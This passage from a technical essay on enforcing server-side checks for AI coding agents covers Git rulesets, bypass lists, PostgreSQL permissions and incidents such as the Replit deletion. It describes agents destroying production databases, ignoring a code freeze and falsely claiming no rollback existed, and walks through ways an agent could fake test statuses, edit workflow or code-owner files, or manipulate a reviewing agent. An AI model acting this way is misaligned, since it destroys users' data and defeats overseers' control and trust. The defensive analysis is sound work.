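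A check at the server can use only the server's own records and the contents of the request. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail, the mail service can validate the credential correctly and still let the agent write to Bob. Similarly, if an agent pushes with the developer's own token, a server rule cannot distinguish the agent from the developer, so Karakun's developer could not block the agent's pushes without also blocking their own.

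A server also receives the result of the work and may have no evidence of how the agent produced it. "Run the linter" is a clear instruction (a linter is a program that looks for likely mistakes), but Voria and colleagues note that nothing in the resulting files shows whether the agent followed it. The server can run the linter itself, which for most purposes is better evidence than a report that the agent ran it.

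Detection after the change can use the most information, including side effects such as a deployment. It can also reveal paths that the inventory missed, as Grafana Labs' decoy credentials did. It suits changes that somebody can reverse quickly and completely, but it is a poor main safeguard against deleting the only copy of something or sending data outside the company. The repair also needs to pass a check, as the 874 deleted files in the Karakun incident show.

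Choosing where to put a check involves a trade-off between information about the task and coverage. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a semantic gap between the level of abstraction at which people express a policy and the level at which a system can enforce it. Zheng and colleagues measured part of this gap in the instruction files of 64 projects. Of 1,127 rules that a system could test from files, commands or connections, only 26.4% contained everything needed to apply them. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task. The agent has much of that knowledge, so a check near it can apply these rules early and explain refusals usefully. But the check covers only that agent on that machine, and only the interfaces someone thought to check.

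### Why early checks cannot replace the last one

Network engineers faced a similar choice about where to put checks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The first computer's disk may return wrong data, software may corrupt the file while copying it in memory, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash. Even if the network were perfectly reliable, the program would still have to guard against the other failures.

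The program can cover all of them with one check at the end. It stores a checksum, a short code computed from the contents, with the original file. After the transfer, the part of the program at B reads the copy back from B's disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A for comparison. The program treats the transfer as complete only if the two checksums match, and otherwise tries again. It needs this check however good the network is, so extra network reliability affects how often it retries, not whether the final result is correct.

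A failure at MIT shows what can happen without the final check. The network there used gateways, computers that joined its local networks, and verified a checksum on each hop between them. Programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Many of an operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly, and the swaps corrupted some of them. Their owners had to check the files by hand against old printed listings.

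For the payment team, the commit that main will point to corresponds to the file on B's disk. Tests on the agent's machine check only an earlier copy of the code. After they pass, the agent may edit another file, a colleague may change main, or a script may push a different commit. Having the server check the exact commit covers all of these cases, just as the final checksum covers every step of the transfer.

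Early checks can still save a lot of time. If a network loses one packet in a hundred and the program checks only the complete file, it has to resend the whole file whenever a packet is missing. The probability that all *n* packets arrive is 0.99^*n*, which is 37% for 100 packets and 0.7% for 500, so a 500-packet file would need about 150 attempts on average. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treat the amount of early checking as a performance trade-off. They add that a function can be less efficient in a shared layer than in the application, because it also burdens users who don't need it and because that layer may have less information. A server rule has both drawbacks, since it slows down a developer fixing a typo and the server lacks the agent's knowledge of the task.

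The analogy with agents is imperfect because Saltzer and colleagues had accidental faults in mind, and both ends of their file transfer were working to complete it. An agent can take a route that avoids an early check, either by accident or because the check blocked it, so there is even less reason to rely on one. According to Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, Clark returned to the subject in 2000, when the Internet had many users who might not have others' interests in mind.

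The argument also depends on identifying the right end. Saltzer and colleagues explain that retransmitting every damaged packet causes harmful delays in a live telephone call, where the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. A recorded message needs accuracy more than speed because the listener can't ask. A team that cares only about the contents of the main branch can treat the Git server as the end. If it cares about what customers use, the end is the live service, and a deployment needs its own check. Karakun's developer recommends separate approval before deployment for critical systems.

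### Where to put the binding check

The binding check, which must pass before anything changes, belongs at the last point that every write passes through. For the payment team's main branch, that is the Git server. A cloud database may have no single point like this, in which case the database server and the cloud provider's server each need a binding check.

Earlier checks should pay for themselves in time saved. Let *b* be the share of proposals that the binding check would reject, *q* the share of those that an early check catches, *L* the cost of a late rejection and *c* the cost of running the early check once. If false alarms are rare, the early check is worthwhile when

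*b* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the server rejects 30% of the agent's proposals, each rejection wastes 20 minutes, and a ten-second local test would catch half of those proposals before they are submitted. The test saves about three minutes per proposal on average. It adds no protection, because the server would reject the same proposals anyway. If the local test also catches bad changes that the server would accept, the team should add it to the server's check, where it applies to every writer.

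If the server lacks information that the rule requires, an earlier component can supply evidence that the server can verify, such as a test result from a named service, tied to the exact commit. If the server cannot enforce the rule at all, the team can move the agent's credentials to a gateway and make the agent go through it. The gateway then becomes the last point on every route the agent has, but people and scripts with their own credentials can still bypass it.

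## Setting version control rules that the server enforces

The payment team's binding check belongs on the Git server because the server updates the main branch whether a change comes from a push, a web edit or an API call.

### What the server does when a push arrives

The manual for `git receive-pack`, the program in Git that handles incoming pushes, gives the order of events:

1. The server puts the new objects in quarantine, a temporary directory that other programs using the repository cannot see.
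2. It runs the pre-receive hook, a script on the server, once for the whole push. The script receives one line for each ref that the sender wants to move, with the current hash, the proposed hash and the ref's name. A hash made up entirely of zeros stands for a ref that does not exist, so the script can recognise creations and deletions.
3. If the script exits with an error, the server deletes the quarantined objects and moves no refs. Otherwise it moves the objects into permanent storage.
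4. It runs the update hook once for each ref. This script can refuse one ref and let the others through.
5. It moves the remaining refs and then runs the post-receive hook, whose exit code it ignores.

A test in the post-receive hook can only detect a bad change, because the hook runs after the server has accepted the push. A test in the pre-receive or update hook can block the change, but the sender has to wait for the result, so these two hooks suit quick checks, such as whether a commit touches a forbidden file. A test suite that takes twenty minutes is better run in advance, with the result recorded for the server to look up.

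GitHub Enterprise Server, which customers run on their own machines, lets them write pre-receive hooks. GitHub's *Creating a pre-receive hook script* describes a variable that records how a change arrived if it did not come from an ordinary push. Its values include saving a file in the web editor, deleting a branch on the website, creating or deleting a ref through the API, and merging a branch through the API. One script therefore covers the command line, the web editor and the API. GitLab also has server hooks, but only server administrators can configure them. It offers push rules as an alternative that users can configure.

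On GitHub.com, customers choose from ready-made rules, most of which work by refusing to move a ref. When a commit breaks a rule about commit messages or author addresses, GitHub leaves the branch where it was, but the commit still enters the repository and people can retrieve it. A password in that commit would therefore leak to everyone who can read the repository.

### Closing the routes around a merge request

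GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a "restrict updates" rule, which allows only actors on the bypass list to push to the branch. The rule suits a branch that only a single release program should update. It suits main less well, because everyone who needs to change main would have to be on the bypass list, which would also exempt them from every other rule in the same ruleset.

"Require a pull request" is usually the better rule for main. It blocks a direct push like the one in the payment team's case, whoever sends it, but still lets people merge. The exception is a merge commit that a developer builds by hand and pushes to main, which can contain changes that were never in the pull request. GitHub rejects a handmade merge that differs from its own if the team has turned on either dismissal of stale approvals or approval of the latest push, which implies that it may accept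 one if both settings are off.

A force push replaces a branch's history instead of adding to it, and can point main at commits that nobody approved. Rulesets block force pushes by default. A plain Git server refuses them only if its administrator has turned that option on.

### Requiring approval

A rule requiring pull requests doesn't by itself require anyone to read the change. *Repository Rulesets*, one project's account of its own settings, describes a rule that requires a pull request for main but sets the number of approvals to zero. That may be reasonable where tests do all the checking, but the setting's name can wrongly suggest that someone has reviewed the change.

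When a team requires approvals, GitHub counts those from anyone with write permission. The agent needs write permission to push its working branches, so it could approve a colleague's pull request. It could also dismiss an absent reviewer's request for changes, unless the team limits dismissal to named people.

Code-owner review limits whose approval counts. A file named CODEOWNERS assigns paths to people or teams, and a merge request that changes one of those paths needs approval from an owner. If a file has several owners, one owner's approval is enough. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls*, a training unit on agents, warns that the CODEOWNERS file is only advisory until someone turns on the setting that requires owner review.

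The unit's example CODEOWNERS file lists its rules in the wrong order. It assigns the security, infrastructure and workflow directories to specialist teams, then ends with a line that assigns everything to a core team. GitHub applies the last line that matches a file, so the final line overrides the three before it and should come first instead.

GitHub now has a rule that does the same job without the file. A ruleset can name up to 15 teams, each with a list of file patterns and a required number of approvals from zero to ten. Because the patterns are part of the ruleset, a commit cannot change them. The rule isn't available for repositories owned by a personal account, which have no teams.

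Two further settings deal with commits added after a change is proposed. The first dismisses stale approvals, meaning those given before the proposed change was last altered. It doesn't help if Ines, a maintainer, pushes a correction to the agent's branch and then approves the result, because her approval is newer than the correction, which nobody else has read. The second setting covers this case by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to push. GitHub describes the second setting as a compromise for long reviews and recommends the first to teams worried about someone adding unapproved content. The two catch different problems, so a team with an agent will probably want both.

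### Requiring test results

A required status check blocks updates to main until a named test has passed on the commit. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules*, the commit must first be on another ref where the checks pass. If this is the only rule, the agent can push its commit to a working branch, wait for the tests to pass, and then push the same commit to main without anyone having read it. The status check rule therefore needs to be combined with the pull request rule.

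A required status check also needs a fixed source. Otherwise, an agent whose tests fail could use its write permission to report a "success" under that check's name. The team can select one GitHub App, an application with its own identity on GitHub, as the only accepted source. The app must be installed with permission to write statuses and must have reported a check recently, so the team has to run the test at least once before selecting it.

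Even then, the rule establishes only which application reported the result. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, runs jobs defined by workflow files in the repository, and for a merge request it normally uses that merge request's version of the file. An agent could replace the test command with one that always succeeds, and GitHub Actions would still report a pass. The agent may also have written the tests, which run inside the job. If the job's token can write statuses, a test can use it to report success as GitHub Actions. Giving the job a token that can only read the repository prevents this.

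Required workflows address the first problem by keeping the workflow file where the agent can't edit it. The Enterprise Cloud edition of GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that an organization can store the file in a separate repository and require the workflow to pass before any merge. The rule can also pin the file to one commit. GitHub ignores filters in the file that would limit the workflow to certain branches or paths, so the workflow always starts. Direct pushes fail under this rule because the workflow runs only in a merge request or a merge queue, which is a list of approved changes that GitHub tests and merges in order.

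A workflow can also run at the wrong time or check the wrong condition. Microsoft's unit offers one that fails unless a human has approved the merge request. It runs when somebody opens, reopens or pushes to a merge request, but not when somebody approves one, so it fails at the start and stays failed after a colleague approves. If the agent then pushes another commit, the workflow runs again and passes because the approval of the earlier version still counts. If stale approvals are dismissed, it fails again, so somebody has to rerun it by hand after each approval. It also treats any account of type "User" as human, which would include an ordinary account that a team created for its agent.

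### Refusing commits by path

The rules so far protect particular branches or tags, but a push ruleset applies to every push to any branch, in the repository and in every fork (a copy of the repository under another owner). It can refuse commits that change any path on a list of up to 200 entries. For example, a restriction on `.github/**/*` covers workflow files and a code-owners file kept in that directory, and stops a changed workflow from running even on a working branch. The pattern needs two asterisks because a single asterisk does not match across a slash in GitHub's patterns.

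The team can let legitimate changes to those files through by putting its maintainers on the ruleset's bypass list. It can also use what GitHub's *About rulesets* calls delegated bypass, in which a contributor asks a group of reviewers to allow a blocked push. Push rulesets work only in private and internal repositories, so a public project has to rely on required reviewers for the same files. Required reviewers protect main but not the working branches.

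### GitLab's equivalents and the plan limits

GitLab protects a branch mainly through two lists, "Allowed to merge" and "Allowed to push and merge". Anyone on the second list can skip the approval rules, including those for code owners. Setting that list to "No one" forces every change through a merge request. GitLab's *Protected branches* contradicts itself about the list's default. According to one table, no one can push, but according to a later paragraph, push access is unrestricted. *Protected branches* recommends selecting "No one" explicitly, which is safe in either case.

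| Aim | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Change main only through merge requests | "Require a pull request": Free for public repositories, Pro or above for private ones | "Allowed to push and merge" set to "No one": Free |
| Approval by the owners of a path | Code-owner review: same plans | Code Owner approval: Premium |
| No force pushes | Blocked by default in a ruleset | Blocked by default on a protected branch |
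| One rule for many repositories | Organization rulesets: Team or Enterprise | Group rules: Premium |
| Refuse pushes by file path | Push rulesets: Team or Enterprise Cloud, not for public repositories | A server hook, on a server the team administers |
| Limit who can remove protection | Organization rulesets, which repository administrators cannot edit | A list of who may unprotect a branch, set through the API: Premium |

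Private repositories on GitHub's Free plan get no rulesets, so a team using one has no server-side rule of this kind to protect the main branch from its agent. GitHub lists required workflows only for Enterprise Cloud.

The two services also combine overlapping rules in opposite ways. GitHub applies the strictest version of a rule. If a ruleset requires three approvals, an older branch protection rule requires two, and the organization requires one, a pull request needs three. GitLab applies the most permissive version, except for Code Owner approval. GitLab's *Protection rules and permissions* gives an example in which one rule lets no one push to `main` and another lets developers push to any branch matching `m*`. Developers can push to `main`, because a rule for an exact name does not override a rule for a pattern.

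The same logic applies between group and project rules. If a group forbids force pushes to main in all its projects, a maintainer of one project can still allow them there by adding a local rule. Before relying on a GitLab rule, a team has to find every rule whose pattern matches the branch and make them all equally strict.

### Who the rules don't bind

According to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, a bypass list can include administrators and owners, the maintain and write roles, teams, GitHub Apps and Dependabot, which updates dependencies. Adding the write role exempts every agent that can push. In May 2026, GitHub added individual users to the options for repository rulesets, so exempting one service account no longer requires creating a group for it (GitHub, 2026). This makes it easier to grant narrow exemptions, but also to exempt an agent.

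The older branch protection rules exempt administrators by default, but *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets* (Kaschimer, 2026) describes a checkbox that removes the exemption.

Bypass lists tend to grow because automated tools need exemptions. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, publishes a procedure for exempting service accounts and applications from its code-scanning ruleset when a deployment tool has to push directly to the default branch. Each exempt credential can then be used to push to that branch without the ruleset's checks, including by an agent that can read the deployment tool's key.

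GitHub has three kinds of bypass entry, which leave different records. "Always allow" lets the actor push directly, and GitHub records the bypass prominently. "For pull requests only" makes the actor open a pull request first, and the actor may then override the remaining rules and merge. "Exempt", which GitHub added in September 2025, skips enforcement silently. GitHub intends it for trusted, high-volume automation such as migrations. It is a poor choice for an agent, because a team reviewing its log for bypasses would see nothing unusual about a push that had skipped every rule.

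The simplest remedy is an empty bypass list on the ruleset for main. If an exemption is unavoidable, splitting the rules into several rulesets limits which rules it covers. For example, a release program that has to create tags can be on the bypass list for tags but not the one for main. *Repository Rulesets* describes such a split, with one ruleset for merge requests, one for required checks and one for release tags.

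### Keeping the agent from editing its own check

Changing a GitHub ruleset requires administrator access or a custom role with permission to edit rules, and creating one through the API requires a token with write permission for "Administration". The agent's account should therefore have the write role and nothing higher. An organization-level ruleset adds further protection because nobody can edit it from the repository's settings, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*.

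By default, GitLab lets anyone with the Maintainer or Owner role unprotect a branch. An agent should therefore have the Developer role, which also prevents it from adding a looser project rule.

Renaming a branch could also remove it from a rule's coverage, because rules match branches by name. Since May 2026, repository administrators have been able to rename a branch that an organization ruleset covers, but GitHub blocks the rename if any of the organization's rules would no longer apply to the branch.

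An agent could bypass an owner's review over two merge requests by first editing the code-owners file. GitHub reads the file from the branch that will receive the merge, so removing an owner doesn't change which approvals that merge request needs. But if the file itself has no owner, a reviewer may approve the small edit without much scrutiny, and the next merge request will no longer need the removed owner's approval. The file should list itself among the paths that the maintainers own, so that any edit to it needs their approval.

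Test files are the hardest to protect. The agent has to write tests as part of ordinary work, so a push rule that blocked changes to the test directory would block that work too. Even if a required workflow is kept elsewhere, it still runs the tests in the agent's branch. The remaining options are to have a reviewer check whether any tests have become weaker, or to keep a small set of essential tests in a separate repository that the agent cannot write to.

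### A configuration for two maintainers and one agent

Suppose the payment team has two maintainers, Ines and Omar, and one agent with its own account. The repository is private and belongs to an organization on GitHub's Team plan. Ines and Omar are administrators and form a team called "maintainers". The agent has the write role. A release pipeline publishes the service whenever a tag whose name starts with `v` appears. Three rulesets cover this arrangement:

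| Ruleset | Applies to | Rules | Bypass list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | The main branch | Pull request required; one approval from the maintainers team for all files; stale approvals dismissed; approval by someone other than the last pusher; only maintainers may dismiss reviews; `tests` must pass, reported by GitHub Actions, on a branch up to date with main; no force pushes; no deletion | Empty |
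| Release tags | Tags matching `v*` | No creation, update or deletion | Maintainers |
| Check files | Every push | No changes under `.github/**/*` | Maintainers |

The code-owners file is unnecessary here because the first ruleset names the team. The `tests` job runs with a token that can only read the repository.

The number of required approvals has to be one. If it were two, Ines couldn't merge her own work, because only Omar could approve it. But with one, Ines can give the agent a task and approve the result herself, so a single person can change main. GitHub treats the agent as the author and has no record that Ines asked for the change. A team that wants a second person to judge such work needs either a third maintainer or a convention that whoever set the task doesn't approve the result, and the convention would only be advisory.

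The agent now attempts five changes.

In the first case, the agent repairs the nightly build and pushes the corrected version number straight to main, as it did in the original incident. GitHub's server rejects the push and leaves main unchanged because no approved merge request contains the commit. The server would also refuse the change if the agent edited the file on the website or called the "Update a reference" API endpoint. The agent can still push the commit to a working branch and open a merge request.

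In the second case, the tests on that merge request fail. The agent uses its write permission to post a status named `tests` with the state "success". GitHub records the status, but the rule accepts only results from GitHub Actions, so the merge stays blocked.

The agent then tries to edit the workflow file on its working branch so that the job skips the failing test. The third ruleset rejects the push to that branch, so no job runs from the altered file.

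On its fourth attempt, the agent fixes the fault properly. The tests pass and Omar approves. Before anyone merges, the agent notices an outdated comment and pushes one more commit. GitHub dismisses Omar's approval because the diff has changed. Omar reads the new commit and approves again, and the merge goes through once the tests pass on the latest version. This is the only one of the five attempts that changes protected state, and Omar has read the commit that was merged.

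Finally, the agent creates a tag named `v2.4.1` on a commit in its working branch and pushes it. The rules for main don't apply, because the push doesn't change main. If they were the only rules, the tag would start the release pipeline, and customers would get code that nobody had approved. The second ruleset blocks the tag. By default, GitHub selects the rule against deleting tags but not the one against creating them, so a team that accepts the defaults would allow this push.

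Ines and Omar can still create release tags, and could tag the wrong commit by mistake. The release job can guard against that by refusing any tag whose commit is not in main's history. The tag pattern in *Repository Rulesets* protects full version tags such as `v2.4.1` but lets shorter ones move with each release, so anything that deployed from a short tag would follow an unprotected ref.

The closest match on GitLab would set "Allowed to push and merge" to "No one", let only maintainers merge, require Code Owner approval, and have no looser rule whose pattern also matches main. GitLab protects tags separately from branches and advises protecting them too, because a branch and a tag can share a name.

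In this configuration, every commit to main needs approval from Ines or Omar, even in an overnight emergency. Adding them to the bypass list for main would avoid the wait, but it would also let any program running with their credentials change the branch without approval. Emergency access therefore needs a separate procedure.

### Does a person still have to approve?

This configuration takes two people's time for every change the agent makes. Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that this is a waste for most changes, though it is a position paper with no new experiments.

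Monperrus first argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. He cites earlier research in which human reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements, and a Microsoft paper which concluded that reviews there do not find bugs. An agent can read the whole file, its history and all the tests, while a person usually reads only the changed lines.

Second, he thinks having humans review agents' code is a dead end. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so either the review queue grows or reviewers start approving whatever looks plausible and passes the tests. The colleague who approved the payment team's version number after ten seconds did this.

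The third claim is that as agents catch more faults, human reviewers have fewer left to find but spend as much time on review as before. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Much of it measures how well agents repair software, which is a different task from finding a fault in someone else's change. The source Monperrus cites for rubber-stamping of agent-written code dates from 2015, before agents wrote much code. He also lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as future work, and concedes that without one, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence.

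He raises the main objections in his paper. An agent may approve a change without mentioning doubts that a person would raise. Models from the same family may share blind spots, so the reviewing agent misses the faults that the authoring agent tends to produce. A change can also contain text that manipulates the reviewing agent, and he grants that there is no complete defence against this. He proposes requiring several different models to agree, which should help with the first two problems. It is less clear that this helps with the third, since one text might be written to mislead all of them.

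How much a second reviewer adds depends on what the first one missed. If the first reviewer misses a share *m* of faults, and the second misses a share *r* of those, the share that reaches main is

*m* × *r*.

Suppose an agent reviewer misses 20% of faults. A second, equally good agent might miss 80% of those same faults because the two are alike, so 16% of all faults would still get through. A human who finds only half of all faults, including half of those the first agent missed, would lower that to 10%. A human who approves nearly everything unread might miss 95% of what the agent missed, which leaves 19%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often current agents and their reviewers miss the same faults. But they show that human approval can be useful even when the human finds fewer faults than the agent, though it adds little if the human doesn't read the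 changes.

That favours fewer and better human reviews. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. GitHub's required reviewers can implement part of this by requiring a maintainer's approval for changes to the payment code and the check files but not the documentation. However, a file's path is only a rough guide to the risk of changing it. Monperrus counts dependency updates among the routine changes that agents can approve, but one such update, a changed version number, brought a known security flaw into the payment service. For a service that handles money and has two maintainers and one agent, requiring a person to approve each change still seems better until there are too many changes to read carefully.

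The rule on the server is needed in either case. Monperrus himself wants a mandatory review before merging, done by an agent with a signed identity and the power to block. On GitHub, that means requiring a status check that is accepted only from the reviewing agent's application, whose credentials the authoring agent cannot reach. If the payment team had replaced its colleague with such a reviewer and changed nothing else, the first push to main would still have skipped review, because nobody had opened a merge request.

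## Guarding databases, clusters and cloud accounts that have no merge request

The Git server can hold a change back in a merge request. A production database usually has no equivalent, so it immediately runs any valid command from a login with the right permission. Most cloud services do the same.

### Why reviewing the files is not enough

Many teams extend code review to these systems by describing them in files. With Terraform, a widely used tool for this, a team specifies the databases, networks and permissions it wants, and Terraform calls the cloud provider's API to create or change them. The payment team could keep those files in its repository and require a maintainer's approval for every edit. But the provider accepts the same API calls from anyone with a suitable credential, so an agent with one can switch off a setting on the live database while the approved file still has it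 switched on.

Engineers call such a difference between the files and the live system drift, and people cause it too. If Ines raises a memory limit by hand during an outage and forgets to edit the file, the next Terraform run lowers it again. Some teams run a program that continually compares the live system with the files and restores the approved settings. That can repair a setting, but if an agent deletes the database, Terraform can only create an empty one from the file.

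Terraform also keeps a state file listing the live resources it manages, and an error there can do more damage than an error in the configuration. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs the course website DataTalks.Club, lost the site's database this way while Claude Code was helping him set up a second site. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Grigorev forgot to supply the state file, so Terraform created duplicates of existing resources. He stopped Terraform halfway, asked the agent to identify the duplicates, and then uploaded the missing file.

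Grigorev expected the agent to go on removing duplicates. Instead it ran Terraform's destroy command, and because the state file covered both sites, the command removed both, including a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day. Reviewing the configuration files would probably not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the state file Terraform was using and the command the agent ran.

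The binding check therefore has to happen where the calls arrive, at the database server, the cluster's API server and the cloud provider's API.

### What a database can refuse

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has five mechanisms that can refuse a change.

In PostgreSQL, a grant lets a role (an account or group) run one kind of command on a table or on some of its columns. Only the owner and superusers (the server's administrators) can access a new table until someone grants access to others, so grants follow the fail-safe default. But grants are coarse, and a role that may update the `refunded` column can put any number in it. No grant allows a role to drop a table. Only the table's owner, the schema's owner or a superuser can do that.

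A constraint is a condition that every row must meet, for example that the amount refunded never exceeds the amount paid. It applies to every writer, including superusers. A foreign key, which is a constraint between tables, can stop someone from deleting a customer who still has payments recorded. But a constraint doesn't block a wrong value that meets its condition.

A trigger is a function that the server runs when a command changes a table. It can compare the old row with the new one and raise an error, for example if someone tries to reopen a closed account. Triggers that run for each row don't run for `TRUNCATE`, a command that empties a whole table at once, and no trigger on a table runs when somebody drops the table. A superuser can install an event trigger to catch drops.

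Row-level security limits which rows a role can read or change. For instance, it can let a support agent update only the records of customers in its own region. Arenadata's *Row security policies* notes that these limits don't apply to operations on the whole table, such as `TRUNCATE`.

A stored procedure is a program kept in the database. It can run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's, so a role can make a specific change without having general permission to update the table.

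| Mechanism | What it can refuse | What it misses | Who can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A kind of command on a table or column | Bad values within a permitted command | Table owner |
| Constraint | Values that break a fixed condition | Wrong values that meet the condition; most deletions | Table owner |
| Trigger | Changes that its code rejects | Dropping the table; `TRUNCATE`, without its own trigger | Table owner |
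| Row-level security | Changes to rows outside the policy | `TRUNCATE` and dropping the table | Table owner |
| Stored procedure | Arguments outside its limits | Any direct access that the caller still has | Procedure owner |

Superusers can disable all five. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, superusers and roles with a bypass attribute always skip row-level security, and table owners skip it unless they choose to be bound by it.

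Table ownership therefore matters more than any single mechanism. The account that creates a table owns it, and small projects often use the same account to create the tables and run the application. An agent that finds the application's connection string can remove a constraint or switch off row-level security before making its change. The remedy is to give the tables to an owner role that can't log in, and the application and the agent separate roles with only the grants they need.

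### Letting data change only through certified procedures

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that military policies concentrate on keeping secrets, while businesses mostly need their records to stay correct. Their general model of data integrity lets users change protected records only through transformation procedures, which take the records from one valid state to another, much as a bookkeeper debits one account and credits another by the same amount.

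The system keeps a list of triples, each containing a user, a procedure and the data that the user may change with it. The system identifies the user and refuses every change that the list doesn't cover. A person must certify that each procedure keeps the data valid whatever input it receives, and that it logs enough to reconstruct what happened. Only the person who certifies a procedure may change the list of who can run it, and that person may not run it.

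Suppose the payment team wants a support agent to issue refunds of up to 50 euros per payment. Omar writes this procedure, and Ines reviews it:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION pay.issue_refund(p_id bigint, p_amount numeric)
RETURNS void LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER SET search_path = pay, pg_temp AS $$
BEGIN
  UPDATE pay.payments
     SET refunded = refunded + p_amount
   WHERE id = p_id
     AND p_amount > 0
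     AND refunded + p_amount <= LEAST(amount, 50);
  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'refund refused';
  END IF;
  INSERT INTO pay.refund_log (payment_id, amount, caller)
  VALUES (p_id, p_amount, session_user);
END $$;

REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION pay.issue_refund(bigint, numeric) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA pay TO refund_agent;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION pay.issue_refund(bigint, numeric)
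  TO refund_agent;
```

The agent's role has no permission to update `payments`, but `SECURITY DEFINER` makes the function run with its owner's permissions. The fixed search path prevents a caller from substituting another table with the same name. The `REVOKE` line is necessary because PostgreSQL lets every role run a new function by default.

Payment 7001 was for 80 euros, and nobody has refunded any of it. The agent makes three calls:

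1. It runs `SELECT pay.issue_refund(7001, 30)`. The server confirms that the role may run the function. The total would be 30, which is within the limit, so the function sets `refunded` to 30 and writes a log entry.
2. The customer complains again, and the agent runs `SELECT pay.issue_refund(7001, 40)`. The total would now be 70. The `UPDATE` matches no row, the function raises its error, and `refunded` stays at 30.
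3. The agent tries `UPDATE pay.payments SET refunded = 0 WHERE id = 7001`, which would make room for another refund. The server answers "permission denied for table payments".

The limit applies to the total for each payment because a limit per call would allow any number of 50-euro refunds. Putting the test inside the `UPDATE` also handles two calls that arrive together, because the second waits for the first to finish and then tests the new total.

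The procedure still has gaps. An agent could refund 50 euros on each of 1,000 payments, or 50,000 euros in all, so the team probably also wants a daily cap. That cap needs its own lock, or two simultaneous calls could both read the day's total before either had added to it. When the function refuses a refund, the error also cancels the log entry, so anyone looking for refused attempts has to read the server's error log. The limit controls money only if the payment provider pays out what this table records. If the agent also has the provider's API key, it can send a refund without calling the function.

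PostgreSQL also doesn't fully separate certifying from running. A function's owner can run it by default, and anyone who can take on the owner role can rewrite it. The team has to keep that role away from the agent and reserve it for reviewed changes. Even then, the database enforces only that refunds go through `issue_refund`. If Omar had typed 500 instead of 50 and Ines had missed the mistake, the server would have enforced a limit of 500.

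### A production database used as scratch space

In July 2026 an agent destroyed a live database with a command whose name suggested it only compared things. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal project's production database on Supabase, a hosting service for PostgreSQL, and let it run commands and repair the schema (the definition of the tables). According to *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the production database's address in the option for a shadow database.

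Prisma is a toolkit for working with databases from code. Projects that use it keep a folder of migration scripts. To find out what schema those scripts produce, Prisma replays them in a shadow database, a disposable copy that it empties first. In this case it emptied the production database, resetting all 22 tables and removing almost 130 records about software tools, 21 comparison setups, and all the users, reviews and likes.

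Prisma then rebuilt the tables from the migrations folder, which had fallen behind the live database, so even a correct replay produced the wrong schema. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared because the folder had no migration for them.

The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other sources supplied most of the content, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site. Antipov and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) both rely on the only first-hand evidence, a Reddit post in which the developer complains that the agent wiped the database within ten minutes. AI Incident Database dates the incident to 28 July. One write-up it lists gives early August, which can't be right because Antipov reported the incident on 30 July.

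Most of the mechanisms in the table would not have helped. Constraints on values, row-level security and ordinary triggers don't stop someone from dropping a table. A cloud provider's protection against deleting the database would not have applied, because the reset removed the database's contents but not the database itself. The reset would have failed under a role that didn't own the tables, because PostgreSQL would not have let that role drop them. A command hook that looked for words such as "drop" or "delete" would have missed the command, which contained neither. Antipov's recommendations include read-only access by default, separate test databases and confirmation before any `prisma migrate` command.

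### Replit's code freeze

A year earlier, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database. Replit is a service for building applications by describing them in ordinary language, and the customer was SaaStr, a community for software founders run by Jason Lemkin. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

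According to SaaStr's own account, the database contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr hadn't realised that the application used this database for both development and live data. After the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands. SaaStr had told it eleven times in capital letters not to make changes, but the freeze existed only in those instructions, and SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a freeze. The agent then wrongly claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could roll it back. SaaStr recovered its data.

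Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The Stack quotes him as saying that the company had started automatically separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation launched in beta. SaaStr lists other changes, including a planning-only mode for the agent, easier restoration, and agent access to Replit's documentation. SaaStr thinks the separation would have prevented the deletion but doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze.

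The separation is now much stricter than a written rule. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only replica. When a user publishes a new version, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from the development database to production. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

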